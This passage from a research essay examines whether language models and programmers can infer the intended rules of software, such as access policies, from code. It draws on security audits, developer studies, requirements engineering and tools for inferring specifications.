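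If the lack of a check were the whole problem, agents should have little trouble finding flaws in smart contracts. EVMbench tested 14 agent set-ups with eight models and concluded that the main bottleneck was finding flaws, rather than repairing them or constructing attacks. This is evidence against the checking view, but in the discovery task, agents write an audit report, which a language model compares with the list of known flaws. They may not have been able to test each suspected flaw by attempting a theft, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would search if they could.

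The balance check also assumes that a contract isn't meant to let strangers take money out. A contract that gives every new user ten free tokens would fail the check even if it worked as intended. A contract with a flaw that froze everybody's money would pass, because an attacker would gain nothing from it. The check is still useful because the assumption holds for most contracts.

Other rules also cover a whole class of software. *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026) presents an oracle for violations of site isolation, the browser rule that keeps one website's data away from another's. Someone has to work out how to detect a violation, but the same oracle then works for every web page. No such rule covers invoices. When Ben reads Ana's invoice, no balance changes, and whether he has taken anything depends on the firm's policy.

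### Crashes also depend on assumptions

Even memory errors are less independent of intent than the Firefox results suggest. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?*, analyse an AI-generated report of a buffer overflow in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Simplified, the code looks like this:

```c
char key[40];
encode(random_bytes, &text, &length);
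if (length >= sizeof(key))
    return ERROR;
strcpy(key, text);
```

The function `strcpy` copies text until it reaches the zero byte that marks the end, without checking whether the text fits. Programmers know it as a common cause of overflows, and the reporter flagged it. But the code rejects any text of 40 characters or more before it calls `strcpy`. A curl developer asked the reporter why that check wasn't enough.

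The report could be right only if `encode` misbehaved. If it returned 40 characters with no zero byte at the end and gave the length as 20, the length check would pass and `strcpy` would write past the end of the buffer. Liu and colleagues point out that such a version of `encode` compiles without errors. Someone who built it and ran it under AddressSanitizer would see a real crash.

They conclude that a claim about part of a program is correct only relative to a set *M* of complete programs that the part might belong to. A bug report is correct relative to *M* if at least one program in *M* has the bug. The curl report is correct if *M* contains every program that compiles, but false if *M* contains only programs in which `encode` does what its name and outputs imply. Choosing *M* therefore requires a judgement about what the missing function is supposed to do. Liu and colleagues propose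 building a runnable program that shows the bug, so that a reader can see which assumptions it needs and decide whether they are reasonable.

Having the whole program removes most of this difficulty, because the real `encode` is available to run. That may be one reason later AI reports to curl have been much better. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote on daniel.haxx.se (2026) that AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities.

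### A check for the invoice display

Writing an automatic check for the invoice display is easy once somebody knows the policy. The check logs in as Ben, requests Ana's invoice and reports a flaw if the site returns it. Running the site shows whether served(Ben, Ana's invoice) is true. But whoever writes the check has to supply the value of permitted(Ben, Ana's invoice), which a model has trouble working out from the code.

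Authorisation flaws lack a check largely because the intended rule isn't known. AnonVul's oracles are no exception, since the researchers built them from flaws that developers had already acknowledged and fixed. A model that writes its own check has to guess the rule first, and if it guesses wrong, the check will confirm the mistake as reliably as it would have confirmed a real flaw.

Turning the rule into a check is still worthwhile, because there are usually far fewer rules than places where the code might break them. If 40 routes on the invoicing site handle invoices, a reviewer without a stated rule has to consider what the firm wanted for each one. If the firm confirms once that customers may read only their own invoices, a program can test all 40 routes and retest them after every change to the code.

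## Do people also find intent harder to recover than behaviour?

If skilled programmers, who regularly work on other people's code, also have trouble finding out what it is for, at least part of the models' difficulty must come from the task. Studies partly support this. Programmers struggle to learn why code is the way it is, but they also struggle with questions about what it does. They usually find out what a program is supposed to do, often because somebody can tell them.

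### Watching developers at work

In *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams* (2007), Ko, DeLine and Venolia followed 17 Microsoft developers for about 90 minutes each. The developers talked through their work as if to a new colleague, while an observer noted what they wanted to know, where they looked and whether they found it. In *The Next IDE* (2010), Venolia listed failure rates for the questions that most often went unanswered. A search failed if the developer postponed it or gave up.

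| What the developer wanted to know | Concerns | Searches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| What code caused this program state? | Behaviour | 61% |
| Why was the code implemented this way? | Intent | 44% |
| In what situations does this failure occur? | Behaviour | 41% |
| What code could have caused this behaviour? | Behaviour | 36% |
| What is the program supposed to do? | Intent | 15% |

The 44% failure rate for "why" is probably too low, because five of those 18 searches were still going when the observer left. Of the 13 that had ended, 8 (62%) had failed, about the same rate as for the cause of a program state.

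Developers found out what the program was supposed to do in 23 of 27 searches. They failed in the other 15%, a rate that is hard to reconcile with the idea that intent is always harder to recover than behaviour. Sometimes the intent was obvious, because no one wants a crash in ordinary use. Two developers found the rule without working it out from the code. One looked in the specification to see which languages a certain key should appear in, and the other yelled across the hall to ask whether "B" was a legal letter in a licence key.

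Reasons were harder to find because people seldom wrote them down. Ko and colleagues report that in most cases the design knowledge existed only in coworkers' minds. One developer described long design meetings that ended in agreement, but nobody wrote the reasons into the specification. Developers needed this history to judge whether a variable's value was wrong, since the designer might have overlooked the value or foreseen it and deliberately ignored it. Fifteen of the 17 developers put off decisions because they lacked design knowledge. A reviewer who notices that the invoice display has no ownership check has the same problem.

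Searches about behaviour, by contrast, tended to fail because of the amount of work involved. Developers guessed at a cause, tested the guess with a debugger, and often stopped once they knew enough to carry on. One had a tester nine time zones away reproduce a bug because only the tester's machine had the right configuration. With more time or better tools, developers could presumably have answered many of these questions, but neither would help them recover a reason that everyone has forgotten. The contrast isn't clean, though, because Ko and colleagues found no relationship between whether a search was postponed and whether it relied on people.

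The study covers few people at one company, and some of their teams were fixing bugs at the time, which probably increased the number of hard questions about behaviour.

### The questions developers call hard

LaToza and Myers, in *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code* (2010), asked 179 Microsoft developers which hard questions about code they had recently asked. They sorted the 371 answers into 21 categories. The largest, with 42 answers, was rationale:

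- Why wasn't it done this other way? (15)
- Why was it done this way? (14)
- Was this intentional, accidental, or a hack? (9)
- How did this ever work? (4)

The question of whether something was intentional is almost exactly the one a reviewer of the invoice display needs to answer. LaToza and Myers found no research that addressed any of these four questions. For debugging, by contrast, researchers had built tools that record a program's run and let the developer ask why something happened.

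Rationale was the largest category, but the combined total for behaviour is higher than the total for intent. Another 12 developers asked what some code was intended to do, which brings the total for intent to 54. Debugging, control flow, data flow, performance, concurrency, and questions about what code does or how it works add up to about 104. The exact totals depend on how one divides the list, and LaToza and Myers warn that their counts don't measure how often questions come up, because people forget some questions and notice others more.

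The same researchers also studied *reachability questions*, which concern what a program can get to along its possible paths, for example whether any path leads to an invoice without passing the login check. In *Developers Ask Reachability Questions*, LaToza and Myers (2010) report that half of the bugs that 13 developers introduced in a lab were associated with such questions. In a survey of 460 developers, 82% rated one or more of these questions at least somewhat hard. When the researchers observed 17 developers at work, 9 of the 10 longest activities involved a reachability question.

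Programmers spend a great deal of time working out what code does, and they may not fully notice. In Venolia's ranking, finding out why someone made a choice is the hardest information need by developers' own ratings, but the second hardest by observation.

### Naur's compiler

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that some of the knowledge behind a program can exist only in its programmers. In the main example, group A had written a good compiler for a programming language, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the annotated code, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A.

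Group B suggested ways to add the new features and sent them to group A for review. In several major cases, the suggestions didn't use facilities that the compiler already had and its documentation discussed at length, and were instead patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Group A's members saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but all sorts of additions had made it useless.

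The patches may well have produced the right behaviour. Naur argues that many different changes can do so, and that only someone who understands the design can tell which of them belong in it. He calls this understanding a *theory*, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense of the word. Someone with a theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the world, justify why it is the way it is, and see how to adapt the program to a new demand. Seeing how to adapt it depends on recognising that a new situation resembles an old one, and Naur thinks nobody can reduce such resemblances to rules, any more than they can reduce the resemblance between two faces to rules.

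On this view, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if computers still run it. Naur says that re-establishing the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". A new team can build a theory of its own, but that theory may differ from the original and conflict with the code.

The compiler story supports a weaker claim. Group A's members could explain what they knew once they saw a particular proposal, so at least some of their knowledge could be expressed. Writing down in advance the answer to every question that might come up is much harder. Naur's cases are also anecdotes, from personal experience or from people who were there, with no comparison group.

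The story also fits poorly with the missing-information view. The documentation described the facilities that group B ignored, so capable and motivated people had the evidence but didn't use it. Yang and colleagues' agents likewise had the facts they needed to find the Keycloak flaw but never combined them.

*Holding A Theory*, a blog essay by codepoetics, argues against Naur that a program does transmit part of its theory, through traces in the code. It says language models lack a theory of the program but are "rather inhumanly good" at following these traces. In the Outline audit, for example, the model inferred the rule for adding groups from the check on adding people.

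An access rule is also much simpler than the design of a compiler. "Customers may read only their own invoices" fits in one sentence, and if it isn't written down, probably nobody thought it needed to be.

### What has to be known besides the code

Requirements engineering is the study of how to establish what software should do. Its standard account comes from *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997) by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, which Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes at length. Zave and Jackson distinguish three sets of statements:

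- *R*, the requirements, describes what the customer wants to be true in the world because of the software.
- *K*, the domain knowledge, describes what is true of the world whatever the software does.
- *S*, the specification, describes how the software should behave where it meets the world, in terms that a programmer can implement directly.

The software will do its job if

*K*, *S* ⊢ *R*,

which means that the requirements follow logically from the domain knowledge and the specification together.

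*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) illustrates this with a lift. The customer wants the car to stop at the floor, but the program can only switch the motor and read the sensors. It switches the motor off when the floor's sensor comes on. On the way up, that happens when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor. The car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops, so it halts a quarter of an inch below the floor and the passengers can get out. With a motor that took three feet to stop, the same program would leave them stuck well above the floor. Someone who read only the program couldn't tell which would happen.

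For the invoicing site, the three sets might be:

| Set | Statement |
|---|---|
| *R* | Only the customer whom an invoice bills can read it on the site. |
| *K* | The account number on an invoice belongs to the customer it bills, and only that customer can log in to the account. |
| *S* | The site shows an invoice only to a user logged in to the account whose number is on it. |

Suppose somebody reads Ana's invoice on the site. By *S*, they are logged in to the account whose number is on the invoice. By *K*, that is Ana's account and only Ana can log in to it. So the reader is Ana, as *R* requires.

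The proof fails if any part of *K* is false. If Ana gives her password to an assistant who later joins a competitor, the assistant can still read her invoices, even though the code satisfies *S*.

The original route, with no ownership check, can also be correct under a fairly strict requirement. Suppose a firm wants only its accounts staff to read invoices, and gives logins to nobody else. Showing every invoice to every logged-in user then meets the requirement. A reviewer who knew the requirement but not who had logins couldn't tell whether the route was flawed. So a reviewer may need to find out facts about the world as well as what the firm wants, because the code doesn't settle either.

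Zave and Jackson add that *K* and *S* must not contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if they did, every requirement would be met trivially. The customer should also confirm that *R* expresses everything they want from the project. This can't be part of the proof, so somebody has to check it informally by talking to the customer.

Jackson also argues that behaviour is easier to pin down than requirements because engineers built computers to fit a formal description. A keyboard's circuits, for example, give a definite answer to whether someone pressed a key. Nobody engineered the rest of the world this way, so people disagree about what counts as a "sale" or a "payment", and any general statement about such things may have endless exceptions. Jackson asks, for example, whether a cancelled flight is still a flight.

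Invoice ownership has similar exceptions. If Ana's company buys Ben's, the firm that runs the site may never have considered whether Ana should be allowed to read Ben's old invoices. In that case, neither a person nor a model can recover the intended behaviour, because nobody has decided what it should be.

### Requirements that nobody states

Software teams often lack part of *R* even when they can talk to the customer. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) is part of a series of international surveys about such problems, known as NaPiRE. It analysed responses from 228 companies in ten countries, collected in 2014 and 2015. Each respondent chose the five most critical problems from a list of 21.

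| Problem | Respondents who chose it | Of those, called it a major cause of project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 |
| Communication flaws between the team and the customer | 93 (41%) | 45 |
| Changing goals, business processes or requirements | 76 (33%) | 39 |
| Requirements too abstract | 76 (33%) | 28 |

Incomplete or hidden requirements came first, though respondents who chose poor communication or changing goals were more likely to blame them for failed projects.

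These are perceptions, usually from one person per company, and 126 of the 354 organisations that started the survey didn't finish it. The list also had no entry for working out what existing code does, so the survey can't show that intent is harder to establish than behaviour. *Req-Space* (2026) still relies on NaPiRE and a 2018 Project Management Institute survey as evidence of what worries practitioners. Respondents to the 2018 survey could name up to three main causes of failed projects, and 35% included inaccurate requirements gathering.

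*Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements* (2016) looked at the causes, using answers from 14 Austrian and 74 Brazilian organisations. Common causes were unqualified or inexperienced staff, missing domain knowledge, unclear business needs and poorly defined requirements. Missing domain knowledge is a gap in *K*, and unclear business needs are a gap in *R*. But because respondents also blamed unqualified or inexperienced staff, finding out what a customer wants seems to take skill, even when the customer is there to ask.

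Some requirements stay hidden because they are *tacit*, meaning people rely on them without stating them. A firm that orders an invoicing site would probably not think to mention that customers mustn't see each other's bills. Developers have tacit knowledge too. *Maintaining Mental Models* (LaToza, Venolia and DeLine, 2006), which drew on two surveys and eleven interviews, found that developers put great effort into recovering implicit knowledge by exploring code and interrupting teammates. They then kept it only in their own memory, so the next person presumably had to recover it again.

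A model can pick up widely shared tacit knowledge from its training data, but not an exception that three people in one office agreed on years ago.

### How far the comparison with models goes

The developers in these studies had help that models in security tests usually lack. They turned most often to coworkers, who were the source in 83 of the 302 cases where Ko and colleagues recorded a developer using one. An agent in AnonVul had nobody to ask. The developers were also mostly working on their own teams' products, so they already knew much about the users and the business. Their 15% failure rate on what a program is supposed to do is therefore weak evidence of how well people infer a rule from code alone. The programmers who took over Naur's compiler without group A's help were in a position more like the agent's, and they did badly.

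"Why was it done this way?" is also a broader question than "who may read this invoice?". A reviewer who knows a rule can recognise a flaw without knowing the reason for the rule. So the high failure rate for "why" questions probably overstates how hard it is for people to learn an access policy.

These studies also differ in that they record only the questions developers asked. In AnonVul, GPT-5.4 did not identify the Gitea release as unpublished, so it never raised the question of who was allowed to download it. If a developer had made the same mistake, it would not have appeared in the observer's notes or in a survey answer. The flaws in OpenReview and in the shop software that GitHub audited show that people do overlook such rules.

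Studies from 2007 and 2010 predate today's language models, and few since have compared people and models directly on the same question about intent. The work at Meta comes close, because the company's system and its engineers both judged whether a change in behaviour was intended. But the engineers had made the changes themselves, so their answers were the standard for judging the system and don't show how well people infer someone else's intentions. A fair test would give models and experienced programmers from outside the project the same unfamiliar code and the same amount of time, with nobody to ask. Both groups would have to identify what each route does and who is supposed to be able to use it.

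## Can the surrounding code stand in for a missing specification?

A developer who joins a project with no written rules can try to infer them from the rest of the code. If 39 of the invoicing site's 40 invoice routes check who owns the invoice, the one that doesn't is probably a mistake. Researchers were automating this kind of reasoning long before language models could read code. This reasoning works well for some rules. Where it fails, language models that rely on similar evidence are likely to fail too.

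### Exceptions to the usual pattern

Engler, Chen and colleagues argued in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001) that the biggest obstacle to finding many bugs was not knowing which rules to check. Linux had millions of lines of code, written by hundreds or thousands of developers, and almost no documentation. So Engler's team inferred the rules from the code, treating each operation as evidence of what its programmer believed.

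Sometimes code clearly contradicts itself. One Linux driver tested whether a pointer called `card` was null, meaning it pointed to nothing. If it was, the driver printed an error message that included data read from `card`. The test and the message can't both be right, and a tool can report the contradiction without determining which one is wrong.

Other operations only suggest a rule. Programs use a *lock* to stop two tasks from changing the same data at once. If the code holds a lock while it changes a variable, the programmer may believe that the lock protects that variable, or the variable may just happen to change there. The tool provisionally assumes that every lock protects every variable, counts how often the code obeys each of these rules, and ranks the violations. If the code obeys a rule in *e* of the *n* places where it applies, the rule's score is

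z = (*e*/*n* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*).

Here *p*₀ is the expected rate of obedience, which Engler and colleagues usually set at 0.9. The score z is how many standard errors the observed rate is above the expected rate. When 198 of 200 places obey the rule, the observed rate is 0.99, so z = 0.09 / √(0.09/200) ≈ 4.2. When 9 of 10 obey it, the observed rate equals the expected rate, so z is 0.

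| Places that obey the rule | z |
|---|---|
| 999 of 1,000 | 10.4 |
| 198 of 200 | 4.2 |
| 39 of 40 | 1.6 |
| 9 of 10 | 0 |
| 1 of 2 | −1.9 |

The researchers read the reports from the top of the ranking and stop when too many are false. A rule that scores 0 may therefore still be real, but its violations come further down the list. With *p*₀ at 0.9, a rule with one exception must apply in more than ten places to score above 0. The two original invoice routes, a restricted search and an unrestricted display, belong in the bottom row.

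A person still has to supply the general form of the rule, such as "*a* must be followed by *b*", and the tool works out which functions fit. Engler and colleagues list one form in which a certain security check protects a certain operation, which would suit the ownership check on invoices.

Another form is "code must check whether function *f* failed". With this one, the tool found 195 errors in the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems and raised 37 false alarms. Of the errors, 116 involved functions that the researchers hadn't known could fail, so the rule that these functions must be checked came from the surrounding code.

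### Rules inferred from running a program

Other tools infer rules from what happens when a program runs. Daikon, one of the best known, records the values of variables each time a procedure starts or finishes. *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) explains that the tool tests 75 kinds of property, such as a number staying within a range or a list being in order. It drops any property that a run violates and reports the remaining ones that are unlikely to have held by chance.

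A property can hold in every run without being a requirement. In one example, Daikon analysed a stack, a list in which the program adds and removes items at the same end, and reported that no item was ever null. This was true only because the tests never added a null item, though the stack would have accepted one.

Ernst and colleagues also passed Daikon's output for some Java programs to a verifier, which proved more than 95% of the reported properties. But a verifier would also prove that the invoice display gives any logged-in user whatever invoice they request, whether or not anyone intended it to.

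The rules Daikon would infer about the invoicing site depend on who used it during the recording. If every customer followed the links to their own invoices, the account on the invoice would always match the user's account, and a tool like Daikon could propose exactly the rule that the code fails to enforce. But if Ben opened Ana's invoice even once during the recording, the tool would drop that rule from the inferred specification.

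### Ordinary use as evidence of intent

In *Toward Automated Detection of Logic Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (2010), Felmetsger, Cavedon and colleagues took advantage of this dependence on ordinary use. They wrote scripts that followed links and filled in forms in Java web applications, as the developers presumably intended. They used Daikon to derive candidate rules from these runs. Their own tool, Waler, then explored sequences of requests, with unknowns in place of the user's input, to check whether a request could break a rule.

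Many of the inferred rules were coincidental. For example, on an administrators' page in the shop software JspCart, Daikon inferred that the user is always logged in, is always an administrator, and always has the username `admin@jspcart.com`. The username rule held only because the scripts used a single administrator account.

Waler filters out such accidents by looking for a rule that the code checks on some paths to a given point but not on others. In JspCart, the page that links to the administrators' page checks that the user is an administrator. The administrators' page checks only that somebody has logged in, so any customer who enters its address can use it. Waler reported this flaw but discarded the rule about the username because no path checked it.

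This filter would also discard a real rule that the developers forgot to check anywhere. Waler therefore keeps any rule that equates data about the logged-in user with data in the database, since these rarely match by coincidence. In scripted runs of a message board built by students, users edited only their own posts. The server never checked that the editor was the post's author, so a user could change someone else's post by sending its number. Waler found this flaw, which is the same kind as the invoice flaw, even though no code enforced the rule.

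The evidence of intent came from pages that steered visitors toward certain actions and from script writers who had to know what normal use looked like. Felmetsger and colleagues acknowledge that this step needs human help. The equality rule also depends on an assumption about what developers want. If the scripted customers of the firm that shares its invoices happened to open only their own, Waler would report a flaw that did not exist.

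Across 12 fairly small applications, Daikon proposed about 177,000 rules, which Waler and some manual grouping reduced to 67 alerts. Eight of these were false alarms, and the researchers counted 47 previously unknown flaws. Waler reported nothing in one application, JaCoB, but manual inspection found two security flaws there. *Toward Black-Box Detection of Logic Flaws in Web Applications* (2014) later used a method that didn't need the source code. It inferred patterns from a few recordings of network traffic and found 10 new logic flaws in seven shopping applications.

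### Combining weak clues

Kremenek, Twohey and colleagues (2006), in *From Uncertainty to Belief*, developed a way to combine usage patterns with other evidence, including names. They wanted to know which functions in a C program acquire a resource, such as an open file, and which release it. Their introductory example has three lines:

```c
FILE *fp = fopen("myfile.txt", "r");
fread(buffer, n, 1000, fp);
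fclose(fp);
```

Suppose a tool knows nothing about these functions. The first may or may not return a resource that the program must release, and each of the other two may or may not release it, so there are eight combinations. The code is free of errors under only two of them, either when `fopen` acquires a resource and `fclose` releases it or when no resource is involved.

The tool scores each combination by multiplying weights. A combination gets 0.9 if it makes the code correct and 0.1 if it implies a bug, because most code works. The other weights are rough initial guesses: 0.8 that `fopen` acquires a resource, and 0.3 for each of the other functions that it releases one. The score for the correct combination is

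0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 0.151.

The eight scores add up to about 0.313, so this combination has a probability of about 48%. The combination with no resource is the next most likely, at 28%. Each additional use of these functions adds evidence, and what the tool infers about `fclose` also helps it classify any other function whose result the program passes to `fclose`.

The tool correctly classified 80–90% of a sample of functions in four of the five programs tested. It did less well on Linux, where programmers sometimes store an error code in a pointer. The original model of resources didn't account for this convention, so ordinary code looked faulty. The tool gave a 99% probability that the function for detecting such pointers didn't fit the model, and the researchers then added the convention by hand.

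On the Mac OS X kernel, accuracy rose from 81.2% to 89.1% when the tool used function names as well as usage patterns. It looked for ten word fragments, such as "alloc" and "get", with weights learned from 100 functions whose roles were already known. Accuracy was much lower with names alone than with both. A function's name and its use are partly independent evidence of its purpose, so each can be used to correct mistakes in the other.

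### What language models add

Engler and colleagues called names and similar conventions "latent specifications", and they had to list the useful ones themselves. A language model can interpret names and comments that nobody has listed. It can also learn from a single neighbouring route. In GitHub's audit of Outline, the server had a strong check for adding a person to a document and a weaker one for adding a group. Counting can't settle which check is right, because only one route uses each. The model could choose the stronger check because adding a group gives people access just as adding a person does.

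Models also draw on conventions from their training data, which is presumably how ABSENTIA's agents could state a property for each route without seeing a policy. But a stated property may be too weak to catch anything. A check that a list has at least zero items, for example, can never fail. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) asked three fairly small open models to insert checks into correct programs. The best, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, scored 0.63 out of 1 for writing checks that hold when the program is correct, but only 0.26 for writing checks that fail when somebody breaks it. More training improved the scores, and current large models would probably do better.

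*LogicScan* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) combines a language model with an explicit search for what similar programs do, in order to find logic flaws in smart contracts. One such flaw cost the lending service Euler Finance about $197 million in March 2023. Euler let users donate tokens to its reserves. The code checked that a user had enough tokens to donate, but not that the remaining ones would still cover the user's debts. An attacker donated tokens until their own account was in default, then bought its collateral cheaply and left Euler with the bad debt.

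Another lending contract performs the missing check when users withdraw tokens. Donations and withdrawals have different purposes, but both reduce the collateral behind a loan. A tool can apply the withdrawal rule to donations only if it recognises this similarity, which is hard to detect by comparing names or code structure.

LogicScan starts with 817,772 contracts on the Ethereum blockchain and keeps the 43,749 that are long established and heavily used. It groups them by words in their names, such as "Pool" or "Vault". A small language model describes each public function and lists the conditions the function checks before acting. An ordinary program then compares the number of listed conditions with the number in the code, to catch any the model invented or left out.

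To audit a new function, LogicScan retrieves up to five functions with similar descriptions from the same group of contracts. When it retrieves five, it keeps the conditions that at least three of them share. A stronger model then checks whether the new function enforces each condition, perhaps in a different form, and whether any omission looks harmless.

In a set of contracts that attackers had exploited, LogicScan found 66 of 70 flawed functions and raised 19 false alarms. GPT-5.2, working without the retrieved examples, found 43 and raised 192 false alarms. In a second set, from professional audits, LogicScan found 111 of 134 flawed functions and raised 56 false alarms. An F1 score combines the share of flaws found with the share of reports that are correct. Gao and colleagues highlight LogicScan's F1 score of 85.2% on the exploited contracts, but its overall score is 77.7%.

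The comparison suggests that examples from other programs help a model a great deal, both to find missing rules and to dismiss imaginary ones. But LogicScan also gathers related code from the contract under audit and queries the model in several rounds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples. Some of the attacks are well known, so the models may have memorized them, although that would also have helped GPT-5.2 on its own.

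### An error repeated everywhere

All these methods assume that most code is right, and Engler and colleagues say so: "Programmers are usually right." If the developers of the invoicing site forgot the ownership check on all 40 invoice routes, the rule would score about −19 and no route would stand out.

When most of a program is wrong, the tool can even flag the code that is right. Engler and colleagues recommend also testing the opposite of each rule, because an unusual check sometimes reveals a programmer's misunderstanding. If developers remembered the ownership check in only one of 40 routes, the opposite rule, that routes don't check ownership, would hold in the other 39 and score 1.6, so the tool would flag the only safe route.

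Copying makes repeated errors more common. In Linux, programmers had copied one pointer mistake into twenty places and one failure to release a lock into five drivers. The formula for z counts each copy as a separate decision, although only one person may have thought about it. The tool still caught both mistakes, because each copy of the pointer mistake contained contradictory code, and code elsewhere in Linux released locks correctly in many places.

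A check that doesn't work can also show what the developers intended. In GIMS, an application for managing internships, Felmetsger and colleagues found 14 pages that anyone could use without logging in. Most of these pages checked for a login and redirected visitors without one to the login page, but the server went on processing the request anyway. Although the mistake was widespread, the checks made it clear that the developers meant to require a login.

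If an application never checks a rule, comparing it with other applications may reveal the rule, just as a comparison with the withdrawal function could have for Euler. This works only if most of those applications got the rule right. If a whole industry has overlooked it, comparing more programs makes the wrong answer look more certain.

### A deliberate exception

Suppose 198 of 200 routes check ownership. One of the other two omits the check by mistake, and the other omits it deliberately because it serves the firm's auditors, who are allowed to read every invoice. Both violate the same rule, with the same score of 4.2. The count shows that both are unusual, but a reviewer needs other evidence to tell which one is a mistake. The name `auditor_view` might be enough. If neither route has an informative name, somebody has to know that the auditors are allowed this access.

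This was the main cause of LogicScan's false alarms. Of the 75 false alarms it raised on the two sets of flawed contracts, 38 were harmless departures from common designs. For example, most contracts for digital collectibles stop owners from naming themselves as managers of their own tokens. One contract allowed this, which the relevant standard permits and which gives an attacker no advantage. The model still reported it, despite an explicit instruction to separate harmless design choices from dangerous omissions.

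Conventions also change. Gao and colleagues note that OpenZeppelin, a widely copied library of contract code, dropped the same restriction in its newer versions. LogicScan favors contracts that have been in use for a long time, so it may treat an outdated habit as a current rule. Another 13 of the false alarms were unrelated to intent, because the contract did make the check, but in a different function from the one being examined.

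A tool that infers rules from common practice misses a flaw when the code it is checking is an exception that needs a stricter rule. OpenReview's group search, for example, would have looked normal beside those of other websites, so such a tool would have inferred the wrong rule.

### An application without peers

Some code has no similar code to compare it with. LogicScan excludes any function whose description is less than 80% similar to that of the function it is auditing, so an unusual function may get no rules. Public blockchains also suit this method unusually well, because hundreds of thousands of programs are open to inspection and many do the same few jobs. Gao and colleagues tested only financial contracts and warn that their results may not carry over to other kinds of software.

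A program may also contain too few examples to compare. In each of the five programs that Kremenek and colleagues studied, about half of the functions had at most two usable calls. A majority among two calls is weak evidence, although their tool could still classify some of these functions because it also used evidence about related ones.

Even many similar applications may supply only part of a rule. Other companies' software might suggest that a second person should approve large refunds, but it can't show that this firm's limit is $2,000 or that one trusted customer is exempt.

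### What consensus can recover

Consensus can reveal an intention that many developers share and most have implemented in comparable places, such as releasing a lock, checking whether a function failed, or letting users edit only their own posts. The missing-information view is too pessimistic about these rules, because the information is missing only from the code under review. A model that fails to use the information available elsewhere has searched or reasoned badly.

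Consensus can't reveal a preference specific to one firm, a new rule that little existing code follows, or a decision the developers made but never implemented. It also can't show, without further evidence, whether an exception was deliberate. Better knowledge of what other firms do would improve the starting estimate in the earlier Bayesian calculation, but it could also raise the probability a tool assigns to the invoice display being flawed at the firm that shares its invoices on purpose.

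## Does the difficulty appear outside security?

If language models are generally bad at inferring what people meant, then in everyday programming too they should be good at predicting what a program does and much worse at writing tests, specifications and repairs that match what its developers wanted. Several studies report something like this, but most of them also measured other things, such as the effect of a tool that discards correct answers. Models also make many mistakes about what programs do.

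### Predicting what a program does

The best-known test of whether models understand behaviour is CRUXEval, which Gu and colleagues released in 2024. It contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. In its main task, a model sees a function and an input and has to give the output without running the function. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports a score of 85.0% for a model that Meta trained on records of running programs. Strings made up 46% of the outputs but 73% of the wrong answers. Many of the errors were therefore probably slips in handling characters rather than misunderstandings of the function.

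*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) uses longer programs, mostly solutions to programming contests. It has 400 cases, each with a short run and a long run of the same program. In one case, the short input is a string of 5 characters and the long one has 1,002. For the long run, models also had to give the values of certain variables partway through a loop and just after it.

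| What the model had to predict | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol with minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the short run | 93.0% | 91.5% | 46.2% |
| Output of the long run | 77.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| Variables partway through the loop | 65.5% | 52.8% | 7.5% |
| Variables just after the loop | 63.5% | 39.8% | 11.8% |

The models had no tools. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Codoku* that such tests no longer suit agents, because an agent could run the program. They propose instead a program with blanks in place of some variables, numbers and operators, which cannot run until the blanks are filled in. The completed program has to follow a given path and return a given value. Even a toy puzzle with eight blanks has 16,200 possible fillings, of which six are valid.

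Five recent models, working as agents with any tools they chose, solved between 39% and 77% of the small puzzles. The best model solved 54% of the large ones. Each puzzle states all its requirements, so unstated intentions can't explain these failures. When a model fails to infer what a program is supposed to do, it may therefore also have failed to work out what the program does.

### Tests that agree with the bug

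A tool that writes tests can turn a bug into an official expectation. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more and charges $5 on smaller ones. A developer writes:

```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    """Free delivery on orders of $50 or more."""
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The function charges $5 on an order of exactly $50 because the developer typed `>` instead of `>=`. A model writing a test for the last line might try that order and, going by the comment, write `assert delivery_fee(50) == 0`. The function returns 5, so the assertion fails and exposes the bug.

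Many test generators, however, treat the existing code as correct. They discard the failing test or send the error message back to the model and ask it to revise the test. The model changes the 0 to a 5, the test passes, and the tool keeps it. When somebody later corrects the function, the test fails, which wrongly suggests that the correction broke something.

Without the comment, the model couldn't have determined what an order of exactly $50 should cost, since another shop might offer free delivery only above $50. So a test that repeats a bug can result from missing information or the tool's rules, as well as from poor inference.

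Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, tried to establish whether models go by actual or intended behaviour. They took tests from 24 Java projects and showed each model a correct assertion together with either the original code or a version containing an injected fault. The model had to answer whether the assertion was correct. These are the results when the model could also see the rest of the class and its documentation:

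| Model | Accepted the assertion, original code | Accepted the assertion, faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% |

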